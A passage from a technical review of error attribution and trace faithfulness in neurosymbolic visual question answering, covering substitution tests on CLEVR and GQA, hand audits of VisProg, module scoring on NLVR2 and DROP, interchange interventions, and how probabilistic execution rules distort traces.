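The detector's design may have encouraged the shortcut. For ordinary CLEVR, it chooses among 48 combined labels, such as "blue rubber cube", instead of predicting shape, material and colour separately. If the restricted version kept the same list, 16 of those labels, including "red rubber cube" and "red metal cube", had no training examples.

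Yi and colleagues also retrained the attribute recogniser on 1,000 labelled pictures with the swapped colours. Accuracy rose to 98.9% on the swapped set but fell to 64.9% on the original set. The network had apparently replaced one shortcut with its opposite. Only a mixture of 4,000 original and 1,000 swapped pictures worked on both sets, with accuracies of 99.6% and 99.0%. The parser received no new questions or programs in any of these runs, so we can attribute all the changes in accuracy to perception.

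Mao and colleagues found the same weakness in NS-CL when it learned its concepts directly from the restricted pictures. When they trained its attribute networks beforehand and then froze them, it scored 98.8% on the original pairings and 98.9% on the swapped ones.

Before any retraining, NS-VQA did worse on the swapped pictures than the four other models Yi and colleagues listed, which scored between 68.7% and 78.8%. So its transparency didn't make it more robust, but it did give the researchers a table of objects they could replace without changing anything else.

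A trace can correctly show that perception caused a wrong answer without showing why perception failed. On Yi and colleagues' Minecraft questions, most of NS-VQA's errors involved objects largely hidden behind others, while the parser still worked. Mao and colleagues traced the problem to training, when the system matches each detected box to a labelled object. Where objects overlap, badly placed boxes get the wrong labels, and perception learns from them. NS-CL, which doesn't need these labels, answered 93.3% of the Minecraft questions correctly, compared with 87.7% for NS-VQA. A trace from NS-VQA would contain the mislabelled object but not the matching procedure that needed repair, because matching happens during training, before any question is asked.

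### Was the information missing from the picture's features?

Photographs are a harder case, and Amizadeh and colleagues took the substitution test furthest on them. They ran ∇-FOL on GQA questions with gold scenes and gold programs, and it answered 96% correctly. They checked the other 4% by hand and found that nearly all involved annotation mistakes, which suggests that the executor caused few of the errors.

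Accuracy fell to 51.86% when a detector found the objects and the programs were still gold. It fell slightly further, to 51.45%, when a learned parser's programs replaced the gold ones. Perception errors seem to lower accuracy by about 44 percentage points, and parsing errors by less than half a point. The first estimate is rough because the 96% comes from GQA's validation questions, while the other two figures come from a separate test set that has no gold scenes.

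Amizadeh and colleagues then drew a stronger conclusion. The detector, a standard network called Faster R-CNN, describes each object by a long list of numbers, its *features*. They argue that if ∇-FOL gets a question wrong with the gold program, those features don't contain enough information to classify everything the program mentions. They call such questions hard, and the ones ∇-FOL gets right easy. They credit perception alone for the right answers, arguing that ∇-FOL's logical rules have no learned parts and so can't be responsible for the difference.

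We can test this conclusion with other models that use the same features. MAC is a neural network that answers in several steps of attention. LXMERT is a larger network that was pretrained on a large number of images with text, then trained on GQA. The table also includes the version of ∇-FOL that adjusts its masks according to the words in the program.

| Model | Hard questions answered correctly | Easy questions answered wrongly |
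|---|---|---|
| MAC | 30.54% | 23.70% |
| LXMERT | 38.43% | 17.87% |
| ∇-FOL with adjustment | 12.91% | 6.32% |

LXMERT correctly answered 38.43% of the questions for which the features supposedly lacked the information. It may have guessed well. On hard yes-or-no questions it scored 63.02%, somewhat above the 50% expected from random guessing. Random guessing can't explain its 25.27% score on hard open questions, but informed guessing might, because a model trained on a lot of text about kitchens can often name the colour of a fridge without using the image. Amizadeh and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They write that LXMERT's earlier training helps where perception is incomplete, and they count this as reasoning.

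The other explanation is that the features contained the information and ∇-FOL's classifier failed to extract it. That classifier is a fairly small network with three hidden layers, and it learned concepts such as "chair" and "wood" only from whether the final answers were correct. A classifier trained on GQA's gold labels might have extracted more from the same features. The 38.43% figure alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to train such a classifier and to give LXMERT the questions without the pictures.

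Applying the same argument in reverse, using the last column of the table, leads to a conclusion that looks absurd. LXMERT failed on 17.87% of the questions that ∇-FOL answered correctly. By this argument, the features must have lacked the information for those questions, yet ∇-FOL answered them from the same features. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky, but surely not all. Between them, the two models answered about 70% of the test questions correctly, well above the 51.86% for which Amizadeh and colleagues consider the features sufficient.

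Rerunning a soft system on a gold scene can also wrongly clear the executor. Every probability in a gold scene is 0 or 1, so the rerun removes perception's uncertainty along with its mistakes. Suppose a photograph contains three stools and no chairs, and perception gives each stool a probability of 0.3 of being a chair. For the question "Is there a chair?", ∇-FOL's rule computes 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.66. If the threshold is 0.5, the answer is "yes", which is wrong. The gold scene gives 0 and hence "no", so the error appears to come from perception. But perception gave each stool a probability of 0.7 of being something else, and hard execution on the same three outputs would also have given the right answer, so the rule for combining the probabilities is partly responsible for the error.

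Amizadeh and colleagues say that their hard questions are hard only for this particular set of features, not impossible in general. It would be safer to say only that the questions are hard for these features combined with this classifier and these rules, because those are the parts that the gold scene replaced or disabled.

### Audits by hand

Systems that call ready-made vision models rarely have a gold output for every step, so researchers have mostly relied on reading traces. In 2022, Gupta and Kembhavi read about 100 VisProg traces for each of four tasks. On GQA, wrong programs were the largest single source of error and affected 16% of the samples. VisProg answered about half of its GQA questions correctly, so if the sample was typical, wrong programs accounted for roughly a third of the errors and various modules for the rest.

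On NLVR, by contrast, where the system has to verify a statement about a pair of photographs, Gupta and Kembhavi estimated that a better visual question-answering module could improve performance by up to 24%. This is an upper bound, because even a perfect module would achieve the full gain only if nothing else went wrong in those runs (see the fourth row of the table).

For the task of naming people and things in a photograph, the main source of errors was a module that gets a list from GPT-3, such as the main characters of a television series, which the vision models then match to faces. If the list is wrong, the labels will be wrong even when the program is sensible and the face detection is perfect. So when a program can draw on outside knowledge, perception and parsing are not the only possible causes of a wrong answer.

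Gupta and Kembhavi also used the traces to reword instructions that had failed, then ran the system again. The combined score for precision and recall on naming rose from 63.7% to 75.7%, and accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. These gains are good evidence that the traces are useful, but weaker evidence about whether parsing or perception caused the errors. For example, one successful change replaced "item" with "kitchen appliance", which gave the object finder something more definite to look for. The original program may have been too vague, or the object finder too weak to handle a vague word, and improving either one might have fixed the error.

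Wrong programs seemed less common by 2025, when the audit in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* found few of them even on GQA. Better program-writing may explain the difference from 2022, but each audit covered only about 100 examples per dataset, and different people may well have classified doubtful cases differently.

The 2025 paper tested improved vision models to support its conclusion that the original ones were at fault. In the audited samples, errors blamed on vision fell by 6 percentage points on GQA, 7 on NLVR and 24 on Open Images, a third collection of photographs. Accuracy rose by 6, 7 and 26 points. The extra 2 points on Open Images may mean that a couple of the repaired answers had been labeled differently in the audit.

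In these audits, the "vision model" category includes networks that also have to interpret language. To find out whether a picture contains a plastic laptop or a plastic chair, VisProg locates both objects, crops the picture around each, and asks a question-answering network whether the object in the crop is plastic. When the network is wrong, the trace contains the crop, the question and the answer, but the reader still can't tell whether the network misread the question or the picture.

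### Larger counts and new kinds of repair

*Vis2State* (November 2026) contains a much larger breakdown, covering 1,709 wrong answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four sets of visual puzzles. Misperception was the largest category on three of the sets, accounting for 44.2% to 54.8% of the errors. On PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, 43.6% of the errors came from setting up the problem wrongly or inferring the wrong rule.

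These figures describe the model's errors when it reasoned in ordinary text, without programs or tools, so the judges were reading written reasoning rather than execution traces. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also the main judge, so it classified its own mistakes. It passed unclear cases to GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers settled any that remained unclear. Every label had to be supported by a quotation from the response that contained a definite error. This guards against invented mistakes, but the quotation could still show a real mistake that had no effect on the answer.

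The full Vis2State system, which can inspect the image with tools, write down the state of the puzzle and run code on it, correctly answered 971 of the 1,709 questions. It corrected 75.9% of the errors in search or computation and 55.4% of those in perception. That sounds like a substitution test, but the system adds all of its aids at once, so a corrected answer doesn't confirm the label that the judge had given the error. A separate experiment, which added them one at a time, comes closer:

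| Accuracy (%) | No aids | Image tools | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 82.3 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 96.9 |
| VisualPuzzles | 61.6 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 73.5 |
| VisuLogic | 35.5 | 43.0 | 37.7 | 43.1 |
| PuzzleVQA | 85.2 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 91.7 |

On AlgoPuzzleVQA, image tools added 9.8 points and code added 7.7. Together they added 14.6, less than the 17.5 we would expect if they had fixed entirely different errors. The combined gain is also smaller than the sum on the other three sets. This is what we would expect if a fair number of wrong answers belonged in the "either repair works" row, which a chart that assigns every error to one category can't show. However, these aids are far from perfect repairs, and some of the shortfall could come from the two interfering with each other, as seems to happen on PuzzleVQA.

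Substitution can also fail when a model writes the program, because the code can contain assumptions about the picture, such as a hard-coded wall position. Correcting the scene then doesn't change the answer, so perception is wrongly ruled out as the cause of the error. Vis2State tries to prevent this by keeping the state separate from the program, which has no access to the image. To test whether the programs used the state, the researchers chose 400 questions with correct results, changed each state so that a different answer became correct, and reran the saved programs unchanged. The programs gave the new correct answer in 98.0% of cases on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% on PuzzleVQA.

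In nine of the 17 failures, the program computed the right new value but returned the wrong answer option or none. The result is still reassuring for this sort of test, though the researchers had selected programs that worked on the original state.

*WINE* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed the substitution, starting with correct inputs and replacing them with predicted ones. Its system runs a program on every combination of attributes still possible under a small vision model's predictions. If every run gives the same answer, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it queries a larger model.

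On 26,018 GQA questions with supplied relations and programs, the system made 5,497 errors. Predicting the spatial relations from the objects' positions added 722 errors, for a total of 6,219. Having a small language model write the programs as well added another 1,669, for a total of 7,888. That last increase might have been different with correct relations, because nobody tested generated programs with them and because the larger model correctly answers some questions that the program would have got wrong.

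In this system, parsing lowers accuracy more than predicted relations do, whereas in ∇-FOL it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on questions from the same dataset. ∇-FOL's parser had an easier task because it was trained on GQA's own annotated programs and could learn the question generator's patterns. Which component is weaker depends on the particular parser and perception model, so a finding about one system doesn't carry over to another.

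Kim and colleagues also damaged inputs on purpose. When they altered relations for about 5% of all questions, accuracy fell from 78.29% to 77.86%, a net loss of roughly one answer for every twelve questions altered. When they altered programs for about 13% of the questions, accuracy fell to 75.04%, a net loss of roughly one answer for every four. Most of the damage had no effect on the result, so many of the mistakes a reader would find in these traces did not cause a wrong answer.

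The damaged programs still had valid types and ran without raising errors. The share of questions that the system answered wrongly without consulting the larger model rose from 7.38% to 10.96%, while the share it sent to the larger model fell from 44.50% to 43.09%. With the wrong program, the remaining possibilities often gave the same answer, and the system used only that agreement to decide whether it could stop.

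## Do learned modules do what their names say?

Correcting one line of a trace and running the program again is a good test only if each operation does what its name describes, and nothing guarantees that in a neural module network. If the find module has learned to do part of the filtering, a person reading the trace may attribute an error to the filter module when it occurred in find.

Subramanian and colleagues measured this problem in 2020 by having people mark what each module should have returned and comparing those marks with the modules' actual outputs. They used 536 examples from NLVR2, where the network decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and 215 from DROP, a set of questions about passages on football games and historical events. Both comparisons used gold programs, so the parser couldn't affect the scores.

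### Scoring modules on photographs

The NLVR2 network builds on LXMERT, the pretrained image-and-text network that Amizadeh and colleagues compared with ∇-FOL. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and four kinds of module return a mask over those boxes: find, filter, with-relation and relocate. With-relation keeps objects that have a certain relation to others, and relocate moves from an object to something connected with it, such as from a dog to its tongue.

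To score a mask, Subramanian and colleagues compared it with boxes that experts had drawn around the right objects. A proposed box matches a drawn one if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. A module selects a box if it gives that box a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match a drawn box, and recall is the share of drawn boxes that match a selected one. F1 combines them:

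F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expert has drawn boxes around two dogs, and the `find` module selects three boxes, two around the first dog and one around a cat. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.57. The overall score is the average F1 across examples. Even a perfect set of modules could reach only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

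| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count adds up the mask | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Count allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden from each module | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretraining of find and filter instead | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7 | 0.47 |

LXMERT without any modules scored 71.7%, only half a point higher than the most accurate modular network. The modular network also produced a trace, but the trace was mostly wrong.

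The flexible version's average precision and recall were both 0.39, but its average F1 was only 0.11, because F1 is calculated for each example before averaging and is low whenever either precision or recall is low. If one example has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.05, and another has these values reversed, both averages are about 0.43 but each example's F1 is only about 0.09. When Subramanian and colleagues instead pooled the boxes from all examples, the flexible version's precision was 0.07, meaning that about 13 of every 14 boxes its modules selected were wrong.

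The method of averaging also affects the scores. Pooling gives 0.11 for the flexible version and 0.38 for the combined version, with a ceiling of 0.77. Averaging over every separate use of a module gives 0.39 and 0.55, with a ceiling of 0.92. The flexible version comes last and the combined version first under every method, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.36 to 0.16 under the last one. I trust the ranking more than the figure of 0.11.

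### How one module takes over another's work

The flexible count module receives the mask and the visual features of every box, computes a sum of the features weighted by the mask, and passes that sum through further layers that output a number. This gives count enough information to recognise objects itself. In one example, find's probabilities were meaningless for most of the boxes, yet count returned the correct number, three. Once count can do this, a poor mask adds little to the training loss, so find gets little correction.

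The simplest alternative is to add up the probabilities, as NS-CL does. Count then has nothing to learn, and any error in the total comes from the mask. But a detector often draws several boxes around one object, so if find selects them all, one dog could be counted as three. Small probabilities also accumulate, so 20 boxes at 5% each add one to the count. The third version of count discounts overlapping and improbable boxes, with fewer than 300 learned parameters and no access to the visual features. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy at the same F1.

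Another cause is the word vectors that specify what each module should look for. LXMERT computes the vector for "car" from the whole sentence, so in a sentence about a red car, that vector may also express "red". Find can then return only the red cars, which leaves nothing for filter to remove. Given a sentence about llamas eating, find selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for eating llamas and there weren't any. Before LXMERT computed the vectors, Subramanian and colleagues therefore blanked out every word that a module wasn't supposed to use, and find then selected the llamas. Across the test examples, this raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51 but lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29.

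The last remedy was to train the find and filter modules on the correct boxes for some simple GQA questions, such as whether there are any red cars, before training the whole network on NLVR2. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy. The gain is harder to interpret than those from the other remedies, because training on labelled boxes may stop find from doing filter's work, but it may also just make find better at recognising things, and either change would raise the score.

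### The same problem in text

DROP's modules return probabilities over the words of a passage, and these add up to 1. For each phrase that a module should have selected, Subramanian and colleagues added up the probabilities of its words and took the negative logarithm. The module's score is the sum over all the phrases:

score = −Σ log(probability given to the phrase)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a passage mentions two touchdown runs. If the find module gives each of them 45% of the probability, it scores 1.6 (using natural logarithms). If it gives one of them 98% and the other 1%, it scores 4.6, because it has nearly missed the second run. The best possible score rises with the number of phrases that must share the probability, from 0 for one phrase to 1.4 for two and 8.0 for five, so the scores are useful for comparing networks on the same questions but hard to interpret alone.

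| Version of the network | Answer F1 | Module score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No gold programs in training, direct-answer module available | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No gold programs in training, no direct-answer module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some gold programs in training | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some gold programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Some gold programs, labels for some module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

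The direct-answer module predicts an answer from the passage without any intermediate steps. It helps with questions that the other modules can't express, but a trace that consists of this one step explains nothing. It also means the other modules get no training on those questions, and it makes BERT, the language network that supplies all the word vectors, more likely to work out the answer internally. Removing the module improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, by 2.7 points.

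Training with gold programs for 4,000 questions improved the answers but gave the modules the worst score in the table. A network can evidently learn which steps to list without learning to carry them out. Simple rules extracted labels from the text for the numbers and dates that some modules should return. Training on these labels lowered the score to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers.

Removing modules can also make the remaining ones do more than their names say. The program for "the longest touchdown" normally finds all the touchdowns and then picks the one with the largest number. Without a module for the second step, the program is just "find touchdown", and the find module has to pick the longest one itself. Subramanian and colleagues report that removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the module score to 8.4. That score is worse only in comparison with 6.5, so the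 network without those modules presumably also had the additional labels.

### Do better modules generalise better?

If find does find touchdowns, it should still work when a new program combines it with other operations. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways. They trained on short programs and tested on longer ones, trained on programs with at most one filter and tested on programs with several, and trained on programs that never combined filter and with-relation and tested on programs that did. Versions with better module scores did not generalise better. In fact, the version with the flexible count module tended to do best.

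Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite on DROP. They trained a network on questions that involve maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than", using gold programs throughout. Adding labels for module outputs raised answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. One possible reason for the difference, which they did not test, is that LXMERT and the flexible count module can classify many NLVR2 sentences without relying much on the other modules, so new combinations of modules matter less.

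*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on DROP, also found a benefit, this time from pairing questions whose programs share a step. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both start by finding the field goals, so the `find` module should return the same phrases for both. Training penalised the network whenever the two outputs differed. This required neither labels for the correct phrases nor the answer to the second question.

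The module score improved from 46.3 to 13.0, though these scores can't be compared with the 2020 figures because they come from a different selection of questions. Answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. It also rose from 29.5 to 47.2 on arithmetic questions with unfamiliar combinations of steps, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that filter before taking a maximum or minimum.

Agreement between paired questions doesn't guarantee that either output is right. In an experiment with only maximum, minimum and counting questions, the ordinary network scored 110.4 (lower is better). When Gupta and colleagues paired the maximum and counting questions, the score improved only to 99.2, because the find module could satisfy the penalty by returning the longest field goal every time. Including the minimum questions blocked this shortcut. The score improved to 25.9, and answer F1 on counting questions reached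 58.8, versus 36.2 for the ordinary network.

### Honest mistakes and lucky agreement

Scores on NLVR2 vary widely by object. The find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Find probably does the same job for safety pins as for dogs but fails to recognise the pins, rather than doing some other module's job.

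If so, the trace faithfully records a mistake, as in the example of the green cylinder that a model took for rubber. But the output of find still scores as unfaithful because it differs from what a person would have marked.

The marking can also account for part of a low score, because water, grass and ground are hard to enclose in a box. The relocate module has to find small objects, which cover 7% of the picture on average, compared with 15 to 19% for the other modules, and its highest possible score is only 0.75.

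The score can also be misleadingly high. Suppose find returns exactly the right boxes, but the flexible count module ignores them and counts the dogs from the visual features. Find would get a perfect score even though its output had no effect on the answer. When count instead adds up the mask, the mask always determines the number, yet the modules in that version scored only 0.28.

Human annotation is still good evidence that something is wrong, and sometimes it also shows what. In the llama example, the picture stayed the same and only the word vectors changed, so recognition was not the obstacle. But a score averaged over hundreds of examples can't separate such cases from ordinary failures to recognise an object.

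Asking people to judge the traces doesn't solve this problem. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge two versions of a module network for CLEVR. One had learned from expert programs, and the other had learned its sequence of modules from the answers alone. People rated how clear the steps were from 1 to 4. They also saw traces without the final answers and predicted whether the network had got each question right. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

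| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct predictions of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) |
| Trained without expert programs | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) |
| MAC, which has no named modules | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) |

The traces that people found clearest were no better than MAC's for predicting failures. Hu and colleagues suspected that the first network had learned to imitate the experts' programs without necessarily solving the questions that way. Their guess is reasonable, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference between the first two networks could be due to chance.

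Even a clear difference wouldn't settle whether the traces were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to spot the model's mistakes from the highlights, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers.

### Swapping a value between two runs

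A more direct test is to change a module's output and see what happens to the answer. Suppose the question is how many dogs there are, and the picture shows two. We take find's output from a picture with three dogs, insert it into the run on the first picture, and run the remaining modules. If count uses find's output as the program requires, the answer should change to 3. If it stays at 2, the number came from somewhere other than find's output.

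Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call such a swap an *interchange intervention*. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. We might suspect that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. To check, we run it on 1, 2 and 3 but replace the contents of L with what the network stored there for 4, 5 and 6. If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If this works for every pair of inputs, and a similar test works for the location of z, the procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that changing a step of the procedure always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

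The test is stricter than checking whether a location contains the right information. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT on an artificial task about how two sentences are related, where it scored 88.5%. They first trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the relation between two noun phrases from BERT's internal values. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the right effect on the answer at only a few. A network can therefore contain information it doesn't use, so neither a probe nor a comparison of a mask with human annotations can show that the network uses the information.

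If both pictures show two dogs, the answer should stay the same after the swap, so even a network that ignores find's output will pass the test. Geiger and colleagues therefore gave special attention to swaps that should change the answer.

### Right on every input, wrong on some swaps

The usual measure is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of swaps after which the network and the procedure give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show with a tiny network that this can differ from ordinary accuracy. The network should return "true" only if both of its inputs, a and b, are true. It treats true as 1 and false as 0, and computes two intermediate values:

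h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. But h₁ and h₂ do not simply represent a and b. If they did, combining h₁ from a run where only a is true with h₂ from a run where only b is true would make the network return "true". In fact, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it returns "false". The network depends on the extra 0.05 that each value carries from the other input. It passes 26 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25% even though it gives the right answer for every normal input.

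No real input produces a sum of 0.95, so the fault is harmless if we only want to know whether the network's answers are right. But people also use traces to ask what the model would have answered if one line had been different, and changing a line can create a combination with this kind of sum.

The same paper uses swaps for training. The network runs with a swapped value, and training moves its output towards the answer the procedure gives after the same swap. One such step brought the tiny network to 100%. A larger experiment used grids of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test grids had digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

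| Training method | Accuracy on test grids (%) | Interchange accuracy on test grids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| With labels for the individual digits | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| With new grids made by swapping digits | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| With swaps of internal values | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| With internal swaps and digit labels | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Labels for the intermediate values made almost no difference by themselves. The remedies on NLVR2 and DROP also train modules to return the right intermediate values, which can improve the values in the trace without ensuring that later steps use them. However, a module network leaves less room for bypassing a step than an ordinary network does.

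Making new grids worked nearly as well as swapping internal values here, so the experiment doesn't show that good answers require internal swaps. On the sentence task, however, training on additional examples produced perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy, while training with internal swaps brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%.

### Which swaps would catch find doing filter's job?

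*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test. The choice makes a big difference for module networks.

Swapping masks between pictures is awkward because a mask refers to the boxes of one picture. The seventh box may contain a dog in one picture and a lamp in another. If `count` only adds up the mask's values, the mismatch doesn't matter. But `filter` would combine the new mask with the features of the old picture, and the result would be meaningless.

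Swapping find's outputs between two questions about the same picture avoids this problem. Suppose a picture shows two black dogs and one brown dog. The programs for "How many black dogs are there?" and "How many brown dogs are there?" both begin by finding all the dogs, so the swap should change neither answer. If find has already filtered by color, its output for the first question contains only the black dogs. When we insert that output into the second program, filter has no brown dogs to select, and the answer changes from 1 to 0.

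The first question alone would not reveal the fault, because find returns the two black dogs, filter keeps both, and count correctly returns 2. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes a related criticism of interchange accuracy, which compares only the final outputs and not the steps that led to them. A good test of a module network would compare the later lines of the trace as well as the answer.

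Researchers could also write a mask by hand, for example by removing one dog from it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that using only values the model actually produces may be more natural for neural networks. A handwritten mask of exact zeros and ones might be unlike anything the count module received during training, so a strange answer would reveal little about normal runs. Each swapped value is realistic on its own, though the tiny network shows that their combination may not be.

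### What researchers have tested so far

Geiger and colleagues tested ordinary networks, so they first had to find where each value was stored. A module network doesn't need that search because every line of the trace already names a location. But Subramanian and colleagues didn't perform swaps, so their scores don't show how much each answer depended on the masks.

Some experiments on modular systems come close to testing whether modules do what their names say. Hu and colleagues' network runs all its modules at every step and averages their outputs, giving most of the weight to one module. The trace shows only that module. When they removed the others at test time, accuracy on CLEVR fell by less than four points, to 94.8% for the network trained with expert programs and 90.0% for the one trained without. The displayed modules were therefore enough for most answers, but the experiment didn't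 test whether each did the job in its name. In *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019) built a model that can infer which programs would lead to a given answer for an image. This tests the model's choice of programs, not the outputs of its modules.

In the closest recent example, *Vis2State* edited puzzle descriptions in ways that should change the answer and reran the saved programs. It also included control edits that should not change the answer. The programs kept the correct answer in all 200 control cases on AlgoPuzzleVQA and in 197 of 200 on PuzzleVQA. Without these controls, an unstable program that reacted to every edit could appear to respond to the right changes. However, these programs are ordinary code, so the experiment tests whether the code uses its input correctly, not whether a learned module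 does what its name describes.

Models that reason with images but have no fixed modules give mixed results. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* altered the intermediate pictures and text produced by two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and found that changing the pictures had much less effect than changing the text. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) tested models that generate images or video as they reason, and found that disturbing the pictures did more damage than disturbing the text. Both experiments show whether a step affects the answer, but swapping in a different step can also show whether the answer changes as it should.

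Researchers have now tried swaps between images in large vision-language models. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) inserted internal values from one image into the run on another with a different correct answer, which shifted the answer scores at some layers but not at others. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), replacing the internal values associated with one country could change a model's answer about the capital. We would expect this if the model first identified the country and then recalled its capital, but the result depended on how the researchers replaced the values.

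A model may also take the intermediate step for some questions and skip it for others. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studied two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and then translating it. In some runs the intermediate result was clearly visible inside the model, and in others the model seemed to go straight to the answer. Inserting an intermediate result from another run had a larger effect in the first group of runs. If learned modules behave the same way, the same program's trace could be faithful for one question and misleading for the next.

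## What does a trace leave out when its modules output probabilities?

Even if every operation does what its name describes, a soft trace is harder to read than a hard one. A reader who sees that filter (red) returned 0.4 for each of four objects will probably conclude that nothing in the picture is red. But the next operation uses the numbers themselves, so its result may contradict this conclusion.

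To count the red things, NS-CL adds up the mask, gets 1.6 and answers 2. Hard execution with a threshold of 0.5 leaves all four objects out of the set and answers 0. The soft answer is a sensible guess, because if the four judgements are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one object is red. But a reader can't find two red objects in the trace.

To answer whether anything is red, NS-CL takes the largest value in the same mask, 0.4, and outputs "no". It can therefore count two red things in a picture and also answer that there are none.

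Soft execution can return an attribute that the most likely object doesn't have. Mao and colleagues' NS-CL answers a query by averaging over all the objects, weighting each by how likely it is to be the one the question refers to. Suppose that for "the big sphere" it gives a red object a weight of 0.40 and two blue objects 0.30 each. The answer to "What colour is the big sphere?" is then blue, with a probability of 0.60, although the object with the largest weight is red.

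### Which formula, and what it assumes

The numbers in a trace also depend on how the system combines probabilities. If an object has a probability of 0.6 of being red and 0.6 of being metal, NS-CL's minimum gives 0.6 for "red and metal", while ∇-FOL's product gives 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the object is in the set only under NS-CL's rule.

Imagine ten objects like this one, of which six are red and six are metal. Anywhere from two to six of them could be both. The minimum corresponds to six, which is correct if the red objects are exactly the metal ones. The product corresponds to 3.6, which is what we would expect if colour and material were independent. We can't choose between the minimum and the product from the two probabilities alone.

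The same problem affects "there exists". Suppose a detector draws five boxes, and perception gives each a probability of 0.2 of containing a chair. NS-CL takes the maximum and gets 0.2. ∇-FOL subtracts a product from 1 and gets 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. So one system answers "no" and the other "yes". The correct probability depends on how the five judgements are related:

| Situation | Probability of at least one chair |
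|---|---|
| All five boxes surround the same object | 0.2 |
| The five judgements are independent | 0.67 |
| Exactly one box contains a chair, but perception can't tell which | 1 |

Amizadeh and colleagues derive the product rules by assuming the situation in the middle row. NS-CL's maximum happens to be correct in the top row, and neither formula is correct in the bottom row.

Colours show the problem clearly because each object in CLEVR has only one. If the perception module gives an object a probability of 0.5 of being red and 0.5 of being brown, the object should add 1 to the count of objects that are "red or brown". NS-CL's union takes the larger value and adds only 0.5. The one-minus-a-product rule would add 0.75, because it leaves a 25% chance that the object is neither.

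### The dispute over independence

Researchers in neurosymbolic learning have argued about whether this assumption also does harm in training. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) give the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. If a picture shows that one lamp is on, but not which, a model should give each possibility a probability of 0.5. If the model can only output a separate probability for each lamp, treated as independent, two values of 0.5 imply a 25% chance that both are on, which breaks the rule. Training that penalises this pushes one of the two probabilities to 0, even if nothing in the picture shows that lamp is off. They proved that a similar bias towards certainty holds for logical rules in general.

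In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blamed the bias on the training method instead. The 2024 analysis used only examples that obey the rule, but the loss function criticised there was designed for both examples that obey it and examples that break it. Faronius and Dos Martires built the traffic light from pairs of handwritten digits, with 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for one that is off, and included pairs that break the rule. The model with separate probabilities no longer showed the bias, but a network with one output for each of the four combinations tended to settle on a single combination.

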